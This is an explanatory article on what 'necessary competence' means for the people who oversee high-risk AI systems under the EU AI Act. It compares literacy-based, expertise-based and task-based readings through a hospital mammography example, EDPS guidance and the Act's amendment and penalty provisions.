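# The competence and domain expertise required of people who oversee AI systems under the EU AI Act

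## What the AI Act asks of the people who oversee high-risk systems

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules apply in stages. The strictest rules concern "high-risk" AI systems, a category that depends mostly on what people use a system for, such as ranking job applicants, scoring borrowers or helping to read medical scans. One requirement is human oversight. A person must be able to watch the system while it runs and step in when something goes wrong, and the organisation that uses the system must choose someone fit to do that.

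The Act requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to have "the necessary competence" but does not define competence. The word could cover knowledge of the AI system, knowledge of the field in which people use it (such as radiology, lending or recruitment), or both. An employer can give its whole staff a short course on AI in an afternoon, whereas a breast radiologist takes many years to train. If the short course can teach someone to notice that a plausible output is wrong, nearly anyone can oversee a system with little training. Otherwise, a hospital could follow its training plan in full and still have nobody present who would catch the mistake.

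### Providers, deployers and high-risk systems

The Act divides the work between two kinds of organisation. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Both definitions are in Article 3, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces from the official consolidated text. The overseer is a human being (a "natural person" in legal language) whom the deployer assigns to human oversight.

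A system can count as high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires a third party to assess the product. The listed laws cover medical devices, and most devices that incorporate AI are high-risk, according to the law firm DLA Piper.

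Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to help read mammograms (breast X-rays). The company that sells the system is the provider, and the hospital is the deployer. The system labels a scan "benign" with a high confidence score, but the scan shows a suspicious patch of tissue. Who should be overseeing the system?

### How Article 26(2) fits with Article 14

Article 26(2), in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires deployers to choose overseers who have "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to make sure that these people also get "the necessary support". In the hospital, an overseer who sees the mistake but needs a department head's signature to change the label has too little authority to oversee the system well. The Act does not spell out what support means, but here it would probably include enough time per scan and access to the patient's earlier images.

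The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. They come in two forms, and some systems need both. The provider can build a measure into the system, such as a screen that shows the scan beside the label and lets the reader change the label. Or the provider can identify a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as a rule that someone reads the scan before seeing the system's output.

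Providers inform deployers mainly through the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* lists what these must contain. The provider has to state the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could lower that accuracy or create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Where appropriate, the provider also has to report how the system performs on particular groups of people. The instructions must also describe the oversight measures and, where applicable, explain how to interpret the output. The hospital has to use and monitor the system according to these instructions, but Article 26(3) leaves it free to organise its own staff and resources to carry out the oversight measures the provider indicates.

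The provider makes a system that people can oversee, and the deployer finds people to oversee it. A recital (an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble) that appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems* gives a reason for leaving part of the job to deployers: they know the context of use and the people affected more precisely, so they can spot risks that nobody foresaw during development. The split also limits what the provider can do, since a manual can include error rates and warnings but can't give an overseer ten years' experience of reading mammograms.

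### System knowledge, AI literacy and domain expertise

System knowledge is one of three kinds of knowledge that are easily confused here. It means knowing a particular AI system's purpose, limits, typical errors and controls. Its natural sources are the instructions for use and experience of running the system.

Of the three, the Act defines only AI literacy. Article 3(56) describes it as the skills, knowledge and understanding that let people deploy AI in an informed way and be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. Someone can have a fair amount of this without ever having used the hospital's mammography system. Generic training, meaning instruction about AI that is not tied to one system or professional field, is meant to teach roughly this.

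Domain expertise is knowledge and practised skill in the field that the AI system's output concerns, such as breast imaging for a mammogram or credit assessment for a loan decision. The skill matters as much as the knowledge, since a person can memorise a description of a malignant lesion and still fail to find one in an image.

### The five abilities in Article 14(4)

Article 14(4) is the closest the Act comes to a job description for overseers. It requires the provider to supply the system so that overseers are "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do five things, listed in points (a) to (e).

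Under point (a), overseers need to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and be able to monitor its operation and detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". The understanding is system knowledge, such as which kinds of breast tissue the tool handles badly or how often it misses a cancer. Monitoring also draws on this knowledge, because overseers can recognise an unexpected result only if they know what to expect. They can learn from the instructions for use how the system should perform overall, such as the share of cancers it should find, but they need knowledge of breast imaging to know what to expect for a particular scan.

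Point (b) covers automation bias, the possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output" of a high-risk system. It particularly concerns systems that supply information or recommendations for human decisions, such as the mammography tool. General AI training suits this point well, because a course can explain that an overseer who sees "benign" hundreds of times a week, nearly always correctly, may start accepting the label without checking it. But knowing about this tendency doesn't help the overseer tell which labels are wrong. It gives them a reason to look at the image again, which helps only if they can read it.

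Interpreting the output correctly, as point (c) describes, takes both system knowledge and domain expertise. A result of "Benign, 97%" might mean that 97 out of 100 scans with that score turn out to be benign, or the 97 might be a raw score with no such meaning. The overseer needs system knowledge to tell which. Article 14 also mentions "the interpretation tools and methods available", which in a mammography system could be a coloured overlay on the regions that weighed most in the result. The overseer needs system knowledge to read the colours, and radiology expertise to notice that the overlay marks a harmless cyst while the worrying patch is elsewhere in the breast.

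The hardest case is point (d). The overseer must be able to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Deciding to override the output for a particular scan takes expertise, because the overseer needs a reason specific to that scan. The text only requires that the overseer be *enabled* to decide, so it could be read narrowly as requiring no more than a working button and permission to use it. That reading would make for poor oversight, because an override without grounds is a guess, and a wrong guess also does harm, such as when a healthy woman goes through a biopsy that she didn't need.

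Point (e) is about intervening in the system's operation or halting it safely, through a "stop" button or something similar. This mostly takes knowledge of the system, so a technician might well do it better than a doctor. The person has to know where the control is, what happens to the scans still in the queue, and how the clinic carries on while the system is stopped.

Nowhere in the five points is there an express mention of medicine, credit, hiring or any other field of use.

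### Malfunctions and substantive errors

The mammography software malfunctions when it does not work as its provider designed it to. For example, it might crash, give forty scans in a row exactly the same score, or file one patient's result under another patient's name. The signs show up in the interface, the logs or the pattern of results, and people with no medical training can often see them.

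A substantive error is an output that is wrong about the case even though the system appears to work normally. The benign label on the suspicious scan is an example. The image loaded properly, the software ran, the log entry is ordinary and the confidence score is high. Only the tissue in the image distinguishes this result from the thousand correct benign labels before it.

The Act has no defined term for such an error, but its wording allows for one. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that leads to certain harms, including death or serious harm to a person's health, so the drafters apparently did not assume that every harm starts with a malfunction. The monitoring task in Article 14(4)(a) is harder to apply to these errors because it refers to "unexpected performance". Article 3(18) defines performance as a system's ability to achieve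 its intended purpose, and the instructions for use state the accuracy the deployer can expect. Any accuracy short of perfect includes some misses, so a missed cancer can be expected performance, at least on a statistical reading of the phrase.

In a hypothetical screening of 10,000 women, 60 have cancer. The system flags 90% of the cancers and correctly clears 90% of the healthy women, so it labels as benign 8,946 healthy women and 6 women with cancer. An overseer who knows the instructions by heart knows that about 6 of these 8,952 labels are wrong, or roughly one in 1,500, but can't tell which ones from the error rate alone. A warning from the provider that the system does worse on dense breast tissue would be very useful for narrowing the search, but someone would still have to look at the images.

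A technician who maintains the software could notice that the image file is damaged, that a required view is missing, or that last night's update changed the scores. None of that has happened with the suspicious scan, so the technician sees a system in good order and has no reason to object.

An administrator who has taken a good AI course is in a somewhat better position. They know that a high confidence score doesn't guarantee a correct answer and that people tend to rely on automated advice. They might ask whether the provider tested the system on women similar to the hospital's patients, or notice that the share of benign labels has risen over some months. They could also send a random sample of benign scans to a second reader. These checks could reduce the number of missed cancers across the hospital. But the administrator still can't read the scan in front of them, so they can doubt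 its reassuring label only on general grounds that apply to any label.

The breast radiologist may see the patch, compare it with the patient's earlier mammograms, and reverse the output for a reason that a colleague could check. But the patch may be faint, and the confident label may sway the radiologist towards agreement. A radiologist who has not read the instructions for use may miss a software fault that the technician would have caught at once. Article 26(2) refers to "persons" in the plural and does not prevent the hospital from assigning both a radiologist and a technician.

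### When the rules apply

None of this binds the hospital yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most systems, but a few days beforehand the European Union postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI. Articles 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under Annex I, Section A, which covers medical devices. The recitals attribute the delay to late technical standards, late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. According to Cuatrecasas, the Commission had wanted the rules to start once it found that the standards were ready, but Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates. Article 4, the separate provision on AI literacy, has applied since 2 February 2025, with softer wording since July 2026.

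Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of systems already on the market, including deployers, only if the system's design changes significantly after the relevant date. A system counts as already on the market if the provider sold the first unit of that type and model before that date. A private clinic that buys a mammography system in 2029 could therefore fall outside Article 26(2) if the model first went on sale in 2027 and its design has stayed the same. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed significantly.

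Medical devices may yet leave the high-risk regime. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving the medical-device laws from Section A of Annex I to Section B. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* explains that AI devices would then remain within the Act's scope but be exempt from its high-risk requirements, although the Commission could still adopt specific rules for them later. The July 2026 law moved only machinery to Section B. According to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026), the wider reform of the device laws was still pending in late November 2026, with a European Parliament vote due in December. Even if devices stay in Section A, the Commission can limit provider duties such as those in Article 14 where device law already gives equal protection, but it cannot limit Article 26 in this way.

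Article 26(2) does not yet apply to any deployer, so no authority or court has enforced it or ruled on what kind of competence, or how much, is "necessary".

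## The legal text: whether necessary competence includes domain expertise

There is no ruling on what "the necessary competence" in Article 26(2) means, so deployers have to work it out from the text. Three readings are plausible. On the literacy reading, competence means only AI literacy and system knowledge. On the expertise reading, competence always includes domain expertise. On the task reading, competence is whatever a person needs to carry out the tasks in Article 14(4) for the system in question, which may or may not include domain expertise.

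The choice of reading determines whom the hospital can assign to oversee its mammography system. Under the literacy reading, it could assign the administrator after a good course on AI and on the tool. Under the expertise reading, it needs the radiologist. The task reading also requires the radiologist, because nobody else has grounds to override the label on a particular scan, but it would let the hospital put a technician in charge of the stop button.

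The expertise and task readings differ more for other systems. Annex III also covers software that monitors students during exams and flags possible cheating. Someone who reviews those flags in a chemistry exam has to know the exam rules and what innocent fidgeting looks like, but doesn't need to know any chemistry.

### Competence as AI literacy and system knowledge

Most of the support for the literacy reading comes from recital 91, which says overseers should have "the necessary competence, in particular an adequate level of AI literacy, training and authority" (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 91 Definition of special responsibilities and obligations for deployers*). The drafters chose AI literacy as their example of competence, rather than medical or financial knowledge.

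EU courts use recitals to interpret articles, but a recital can't override an article or create a duty by itself. The phrase "in particular" also normally introduces an example. A law requiring drivers to keep their cars safe, in particular the brakes, would still prohibit bald tyres. As the recital is punctuated, "in particular" could apply to AI literacy alone or to literacy, training and authority together. The narrower reading is probably right, because Article 26(2) lists competence, training and authority as separate requirements. On either reading, an overseer must have AI literacy, and the recital leaves room for competence to include other things.

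A defender of the literacy reading could reply that AI literacy is a broad idea. The definition in Article 3(56) takes account of people's "respective rights and obligations", so an overseer may need much more literacy than an office worker who uses a chatbot. Recital 20, in the copy published by Springlex (2024), adds that what people need to know varies with the context and can include suitable ways to interpret a system's output, much like point (c) of Article 14(4). Cabral (2025), in a legal commentary on Article 4, treats that article and the human oversight provisions as parts of a wider effort to promote AI literacy. This is a fair description of the Act, but it doesn't show that literacy is enough for oversight, because provisions that promote literacy can demand other things too.

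The definition of AI literacy is also hard to read as including domain expertise, because it covers "affected persons" as well as providers and deployers. The woman whose mammogram the hospital is reading is an affected person, and it would be odd to say that she lacks AI literacy because she can't find a tumour in an X-ray. Article 4 supports the same reading. It requires organisations to consider their staff's "technical knowledge, experience, education and training" when they choose literacy measures, so it treats professional background as something staff already have rather than something the measures should provide.

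*An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), from the think tank Interface, shows what a demanding version of the literacy reading might look like in practice. It sorts workers into three tiers. Everyone gets general awareness of AI, and people who use a specific system for their job learn its limits and how to verify its outputs. Those who operate or oversee high-risk systems need "deep system-specific competence", which includes monitoring, detecting bias, and recognising malfunctions and drift (a gradual change in how a system performs). Employers would assess this competence, document the result and review it at least once a year.

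Yet Interface assigns the tiers without regard to job title or technical background, and its list for overseers does not include domain expertise. The list does include knowing when to override the system, which in the case of the suspicious scan requires knowing what a tumour looks like. However, Interface wrote the framework mainly for Article 4, and it advises organisations to coordinate their literacy measures with the separate requirements of Articles 14 and 26.

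A cruder version of the literacy reading, on which a course certificate proves competence, fails because Article 26(2) lists "competence" and "training" as separate requirements, and courts generally assume that each word in a law adds meaning. Someone can complete a course without becoming competent, while an excellent radiologist who has never seen the software may have plenty of competence but still need training. The separate listing doesn't show what the competence must be in, though, so it gives little support to a requirement of domain expertise.

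### How the 2026 change to Article 4 affects the literacy reading

The EU has weakened the general AI literacy duty, which is a difficulty for anyone who equates competence with AI literacy. In November 2025 the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have removed that duty from companies altogether and required the Commission and the Member States to encourage AI literacy instead. The proposal described the existing duty as "unspecified" and added that "training obligations for high-risk deployers remain".

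The law firm Taylor Wessing warned in *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act* that the idea could reduce literacy to a general aspiration, with less training and more people failing to question AI. The EU's data protection bodies also had concerns. The Parliament and the Council left the duty with companies but softened it. Parliament adopted the compromise on 16 June 2026, as its resolution *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records, and the new Article 4 took effect on 27 July.

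Readers can compare the two versions line by line in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke.

| | Original Article 4 | Article 4 since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Providers and deployers | Providers and deployers |
| What they must do | "take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" | "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" |
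| Whose literacy | Staff, and others who operate or use AI systems on the organisation's behalf | The same people |
| What they must consider | People's knowledge, experience, education and training, the context of use, and the people affected | The same factors |
| Level for each individual | Covered only by the word "sufficient" | No duty to guarantee any specific level |
| Role of public bodies | None | The Commission and Member States support organisations, the Commission publishes practical examples, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board adopts recommendations |

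The words "to their best extent" already made the old duty partly one of effort. The amendment removed the requirement to aim for a sufficient level of literacy and instead requires organisations to help their people learn. According to recital 8 of the amending regulation, a strict duty to ensure sufficient literacy did not suit every kind of organisation and particularly burdened smaller firms.

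Article 26(2), by contrast, requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who *have* the necessary competence. Suppose the hospital runs a well-designed course, and the administrator attends every session but understands very little. The hospital has probably complied with Article 4, but if it then makes the administrator the overseer, it breaches Article 26(2) on any of the three readings.

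The two duties were already separate before the amendment, and the Commission's sentence about "training obligations" treats them as separate. The sentence is slightly imprecise, since Article 26(2) covers competence as well as training. A court also might not give it much weight, because it comes from the explanation of a proposal that Parliament and the Council later rewrote. But the Commission's detailed list of changes did not alter the substance of Articles 14 and 26, and the duty in Article 26(2) remained after the negotiations.

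The amendment to Article 4 helps the literacy reading in one way. Before July 2026, someone could object that if competence only meant literacy, Article 26(2) would add very little to Article 4, which already required a sufficient level of AI literacy for everyone who worked with AI. Now, even on the literacy reading, Article 26(2) would add a requirement that the overseer reach an adequate level. Under the new sentence in Article 4, "this obligation" does not require a guaranteed level, but the phrase refers to the Article 4 duty and not to Article 26. Recital 91 still refers to "an adequate level" for overseers.

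The amendment is a bigger problem for deployers that hoped to meet both Article 4 and Article 26 with one course for all staff. That was always risky, and it is harder to defend now that a course can satisfy Article 4 without bringing any particular person up to any particular level. Even under the literacy reading, a deployer would have to check what the overseer knows. Article 4 already applies, while the hospital's duties under Article 26 start in August 2028 at the earliest. A hospital that builds its training around Article 4 could therefore spend two years preparing people for the easier of the two duties.

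### Competence as always including domain expertise

The best textual argument for requiring domain expertise is in Article 14(5), on remote biometric identification systems. These systems identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a camera with faces in a database. In the European Commission's current text, at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" must separately verify and confirm a match before a deployer acts on it. The same phrase appears in Article 26(2).

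Suppose a stadium lawfully uses such a system, and it matches a visitor to a photograph of someone with a ban. To verify the match, each of the two people has to judge whether the two faces belong to the same person. Someone who knows the system's error rate but is bad at comparing strangers' faces can't do this. So in Article 14(5), at least, competence has to include some skill in the output's subject matter. Lawyers normally give a phrase the same meaning throughout a regulation, so this is a serious problem for the literacy reading.

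Article 14(5) gives only limited support to the view that necessary competence includes domain expertise. The skill it requires follows from a specific task, verifying an identification, and a different task could call for a different skill. The paragraph is also narrow, because EU or national law can waive the two-person check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

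The drafting history is mixed as well. Article 14(1) of the Commission's first proposal for the Act, published in April 2021, already required high-risk systems to be designed so that people could oversee them effectively, as *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) explains. But the words "necessary competence, training and authority" appeared only in a recital, and no article obliged the organisation using the system to choose competent overseers. *EU AI Act human oversight*, an online guide to the Act, therefore describes the proposal as thinner than the final Act.

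The Council, which represents the national governments, agreed its version in December 2022. It kept the phrase "necessary competence, training and authority" in the recital and also put it in an article, as a duty for organisations that use high-risk systems. Parliament's version of June 2023 went further and would have required overseers to be competent, "properly qualified" and trained, and to have the resources they needed. A separate provision would have required a sufficient level of AI literacy. The final Article 26(2) keeps the Council's wording and adds "the necessary support", but omits "properly qualified".

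Those words would naturally have supported the expertise reading, because a qualification usually means something like a degree or a licence. Dropping them suggests that the negotiators did not want to require formal qualifications from every overseer of every high-risk system. It doesn't show that they thought expertise unnecessary. They may have thought that "competence" already covered it, and a person can have domain expertise without formal qualifications, as a recruiter with twenty years' experience and no certificate does. Parliament's version is also a problem for the literacy reading, because it required both AI literacy and competence, so Parliament at least did not treat the two as synonyms.

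Opponents of the expertise reading can also point to Article 70(3), which covers the national authorities that enforce the Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 70*, the "competences and expertise" of these authorities' staff must include an in-depth understanding of AI technologies, data, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, and health and safety risks, along with knowledge of the relevant standards and laws. So the drafters spelled out expertise when they wanted to require it, but in Article 26(2) they wrote "competence" without mentioning expertise.

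The contrast with Article 70(3) is a decent reason to doubt that the Act *always* requires domain expertise, but it gives little reason to think that the Act never does. Article 26(2) does not mention an understanding of AI technologies either, and nobody concludes that overseers can do without one. There is also an obvious reason for the difference, since the authorities in Article 70(3) all have roughly the same job and one list can describe it, whereas Article 26(2) has to cover hospital wards, banks, exam boards and border posts.

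Article 26(3) creates more difficulty for the expertise reading. In the European Commission's text, the duty to assign competent overseers is "without prejudice" to the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. If every overseer needed domain expertise, the hospital could not have a technician watch the system overnight with a radiologist on call. That arrangement seems sensible and seems to be the sort of choice that Article 26(3) protects. But the freedom covers only how the hospital organises competent people. If it also covered whether they were competent, Article 26(2) would have no effect.

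Article 26(3) also preserves deployers' duties under other EU and national law, so a rule that only doctors may make a diagnosis continues to apply whatever "competence" means in the AI Act. Under Article 26(5), banks and other financial institutions that comply with the internal governance rules of financial services law are treated as having met the duty to monitor a system, but not the duty to assign competent overseers. A bank that follows those rules still has to check whether the person overseeing its credit-scoring system is competent.

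The exam software is probably the clearest counterexample to the expertise reading. Calling exam supervision a domain, with the exam rules as its body of expertise, would make the reading fit this case but would also make it the same as the task reading. "Domain expertise" could then mean anything from a morning spent studying the exam rules to ten years of work in radiology, depending on what the overseer has to do.

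### Competence as whatever the oversight tasks require

What competence is "necessary" depends on what it is for. Article 26(2) refers to human oversight, and the recitals are a little more specific. Recital 73 refers to the competence, training and authority "to carry out that role", without mentioning AI literacy. Recital 91 emphasises AI literacy, but says that overseers need competence, training and authority to properly fulfil their tasks, which Article 14 describes. This makes the task reading the most natural of the three. It can also explain why only one of the recitals mentions AI literacy, since every overseer needs some, but it is only one part of the necessary competence.

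The task reading also fits the purpose of oversight. Under Article 14(2), oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that persist despite the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. One of those requirements is accuracy, but a mammography system can meet it and still miss some cancers. Missed cancers are therefore among the risks that persist, and an overseer who can recognise only malfunctions does nothing to reduce them.

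To apply the task reading, a deployer could ask what harm a wrong output would do, and then what a person would have to know to notice the error. With the mammogram, the overseer would have to know radiology. With a system that ranks job applicants, the overseer has to understand the job well enough to notice a strong candidate near the bottom of the list. But if the worry is that the system ranks women lower across hundreds of applications, experience in recruitment may be less useful than a table of results by sex and someone who can read it. With a credit score, the overseer might need to know whether a self-employed applicant's uneven income is a warning sign or normal for that trade.

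One objection is that the five points in Article 14(4) only oblige providers to enable overseers, and impose no tasks on deployers. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) presents the same points as abilities that oversight personnel should have. This is a natural summary, but it leaves out that the duty falls on the provider. Strictly speaking, a provider could meet that duty by supplying a hospital with a system that can be fully overseen, even if nobody at the hospital can read a mammogram.

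This is true, but it explains why the Act needs Article 26(2). A system designed to enable oversight does very little for someone incapable of the tasks, so the provider's effort would be wasted if the deployer could choose such a person. The link between the two articles is still an inference, since Article 26(2) doesn't expressly refer to Article 14(4), but it seems a fairly safe one.

Overseers need the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", but a hospital probably could not use this qualification to argue against having a radiologist at every screen on the ground of expense alone. Article 14(3) ties oversight measures to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, and does not mention the deployer's budget. The qualification gives more room where the stakes are low, or where another safeguard would catch the error. For example, if two radiologists already read every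 scan independently of the software, the person watching the software might reasonably need less expertise.

A more serious problem with the task reading is uncertainty. An employer that uses a ranking tool would have to work out for itself whether its overseer needs two years' experience in recruitment or ten, or whether a sensible line manager would do, and two careful employers could reach different answers. The literacy reading is much easier to administer, and a court that cared about predictability might prefer it for that reason.

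The provider's instructions for use can remove some of the uncertainty. Deployers must follow them under Article 26(1), and the Act's definition of a system's intended purpose includes the conditions of use that the provider specifies. If the provider specifies that the mammography system is for qualified radiologists, a hospital that hands it to an administrator breaks Article 26(1), whatever "competence" means. But a provider that wants to sell its system has a reason not to insist on scarce specialists. So the instructions can raise the standard for a particular system, but undemanding instructions don't show that the Act requires little competence. Overseers also may not learn enough by reading the instructions. Even under the old Article 4, the European Commission's *AI Literacy* questions and answers warned that asking staff to read them might be insufficient in many cases.

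In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux argued that the draft Act showed concern for overseers' competence but gave little guidance on how to make oversight effective. That criticism still applies to the final text, which has more about the overseer's position but no standard for how well anyone must perform. Laux also distinguishes between oversight in which a human takes part in making the decision and oversight in which a human only corrects it. This distinction can supply some of the missing guidance. A radiologist who signs off every report is making the decision and has to be capable of making it without the software. A person who reviews monthly error rates is correcting the system and can manage with more knowledge of statistics and less of radiology.

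*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), by Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, questions whether overseers' awareness of automation bias is the right thing to regulate. It argues that a system's design and its context of use also cause the bias, and that the Act's focus on providers does not deal with these causes adequately. One reply is that the deployer controls much of the context and must provide competent people and support them under Article 26(2), so Articles 14 and 26 together leave a smaller gap than Article 14 alone. But the doubt about awareness is still a problem for the literacy reading, because awareness is what a general AI course is best placed to teach. Such a course adds little safety if awareness does not change what overseers do, and finding out whether it does requires experiments rather than legal interpretation.

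### Penalties for inadequate literacy measures and for incompetent overseers

The two duties also differ in what a breach can cost. Article 99, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, sets fines for breaching Article 26 of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limit for small and medium-sized enterprises is whichever is lower, and the 2026 amendments extended this concession to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown that category. A private hospital group with a turnover of €800 million could be fined up to €24 million for assigning incompetent overseers, while a small clinic with a turnover of €4 million could be fined up to €120,000.

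Public hospitals have the same duty as private ones to assign competent overseers, but the fines they risk could be much smaller. Article 99(8) lets each Member State decide to what extent its authorities can fine public bodies.

Unlike the provisions in the €15 million group, Article 4 has no maximum fine set at EU level, so penalties for inadequate literacy measures depend on national law. Article 99(1) requires Member States to set penalties that are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and the amended version makes clear that these may include administrative fines for any infringement of the Act. The softer Article 4 is therefore still enforceable, but a company could face a higher penalty for the same poor training programme in one country than in another.

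Enforcement of Article 4 is at an early stage. Ropes & Gray's *Five takeaways from the EU Commission's AI Literacy Q&As* reported in 2025 that regulators would begin to enforce it on 3 August 2026, and that private parties could bring claims before then. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, several Member States had still not appointed all the authorities meant to supervise AI systems.

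Organisations may face liability as well as fines. The Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, warns in its *AI literacy* guidance that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm, and recommends that organisations keep good records of their measures. *AI literacy workplace framework*, an earlier Interface paper, likewise notes that liability persists when untrained staff are linked to an incident. A patient whose cancer was missed might therefore have a claim against the hospital even if no regulator had examined its training programme.

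The choice of reading would affect how an authority proves a breach of Article 26(2). On the literacy reading, it could ask for course records and test results, although these may be weaker evidence than they look. Interface cites a 2024 review which found that the validated tests of AI literacy were designed for students and the general public, and that few had gone through more than basic checks. On the task reading, the authority would have to find out whether the overseer could do the job. It might show them old scans, including some that the system had wrongly labelled benign, and count how many of those errors they caught. Such a test would be slower and more expensive than checking certificates, and people could reasonably disagree about the pass mark.

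When an authority sets the fine, Article 99(7) requires it to consider, among other things, the gravity of the infringement, the number of people affected, whether the deployer was negligent, and what technical and organisational measures it had taken. A hospital that had tested its overseers on difficult scans before assigning them would have good evidence on the last two points, even if one of those overseers later missed a cancer.

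## Guidance from regulators and rules for licensed professions

Some regulators already recommend testing overseers in this way. The most detailed advice comes from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data and enforces the AI Act against them. It has no such power over ordinary hospitals or banks, so for them its advice is only as persuasive as its reasoning.

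### The EDPS on expertise and training

The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (September 2025) explains why human review of automated decisions often fails. It concludes that effective oversight of some systems "might only be possible" if the operator has the necessary expertise in the field, such as radiology for a system that looks for disease in MRI scans or finance for one that scores mortgage applicants.

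One reason is that people who feel unqualified tend to defer. When a system works on specialised data, operators may accept its output because it seems expert, even if they have the authority to reject it. So giving the hospital's administrator full power to override the "benign" label might achieve very little.

The EDPS also lists the minimum that training should cover. Operators should learn how the system works and where its limits are, see a sample of its past failures, and practise the procedures and controls. They should know the purpose of the review, including whether a false alarm or a missed case does more harm. Where a decision has no objectively right answer, they need criteria for judging it. Nearly all of this is about the system or the task. The EDPS mentions domain expertise only in its description of the operator's profile, so it apparently expects operators to have that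 expertise before they are trained.

The EDPS says that expertise is necessary only in "some cases", which fits the task reading quite well. But it also says that it is not offering a legal interpretation, so a hospital can't cite the paper as an official view of Article 26(2).

### How the EDPS checklist would work in a hospital or bank

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, from May 2026, calls for expertise more directly. Its controls for any system whose decisions or recommendations may affect individuals include the heading "Users are qualified in the relevant domain". A qualified user would be, for example, a radiologist who reads mammograms or a loan officer who can assess a borrower's finances.

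The item under that heading is a competency matrix, a table of what each role has to know. A hypothetical one for the mammography system might look like this:

| Role | Reading mammograms | This system's typical errors | Stopping the system safely | Interpreting error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast radiologist | Expert | Good | Basic | Basic |
| Technician | None | Good | Expert | Good |
| Administrator | None | Basic | Basic | Good |

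The second column shows the hospital that neither the technician nor the administrator should have sole charge of the benign labels. A bank could make a similar matrix for its credit-scoring system, with a column for the ability to read a self-employed applicant's accounts. The usefulness of a matrix depends on the levels the organisation sets, though, because if the bank requires very little of its loan officers, all of them will meet the standard.

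The EDPS also recommends periodic tests in which operators decide without the system. The hospital could give its radiologists fifty old, unlabelled scans with known outcomes to check whether years of working with the software have weakened their ability to read mammograms unaided. A bank would find such a test harder to mark, because it knows which past borrowers repaid but usually can't know whether the applicants it rejected would have.

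Another item is the regular injection of anomalies, which are deliberate errors added to normal work to test whether operators notice them. Airport security already does something similar with Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS described in its 2025 paper. The software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable intervals, and the screener immediately learns whether they caught or missed the item. The hospital could mix in old scans of confirmed cancers, falsely labelled "benign". The bank could add an invented application with a good score and payslips that don't match the bank statements.

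Injecting errors lets a hospital test its overseer without waiting for real errors, which may be too rare to reveal much. In the earlier example of 10,000 women, only 6 of the 8,952 benign labels were wrong. The hospital would still need to inject a fair number of errors. If an overseer catches 8 out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate is about 44% to 97%. If the overseer catches 80 out of 100, the interval narrows to about 71% to 87%.

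The test can also overstate how well the overseer catches errors in ordinary work. If one in fifty benign labels is a planted error, the overseer meets errors about thirty times as often as usual and may be unusually alert. The EDPS adds that planted errors must not affect individuals or harm operators' performance, so the hospital must keep the planted scans out of patients' records, and the bank must not pay out the invented loan.

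Other items include independent review of high-stakes decisions by more than one person, and performance indicators such as the error detection rate and the frequency of overrides. Override frequency is easy to misread, because a perfect overseer in the screening example would reverse fewer than one in a thousand benign labels, and one who paid no attention would reverse none. The hospital could hardly tell them apart from the override rate alone, which is a good reason to inject errors.

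The EDPS offers the checklist to EU institutions for voluntary self-assessment and says that it is not a formal compliance tool.

### The data protection test of competence

Data protection law addressed a similar question before the AI Act. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation could try to avoid the restriction by having an employee click "approve" on every case. To prevent this, guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require the reviewer to have "the authority and competence to change the decision" and to consider all the relevant data.

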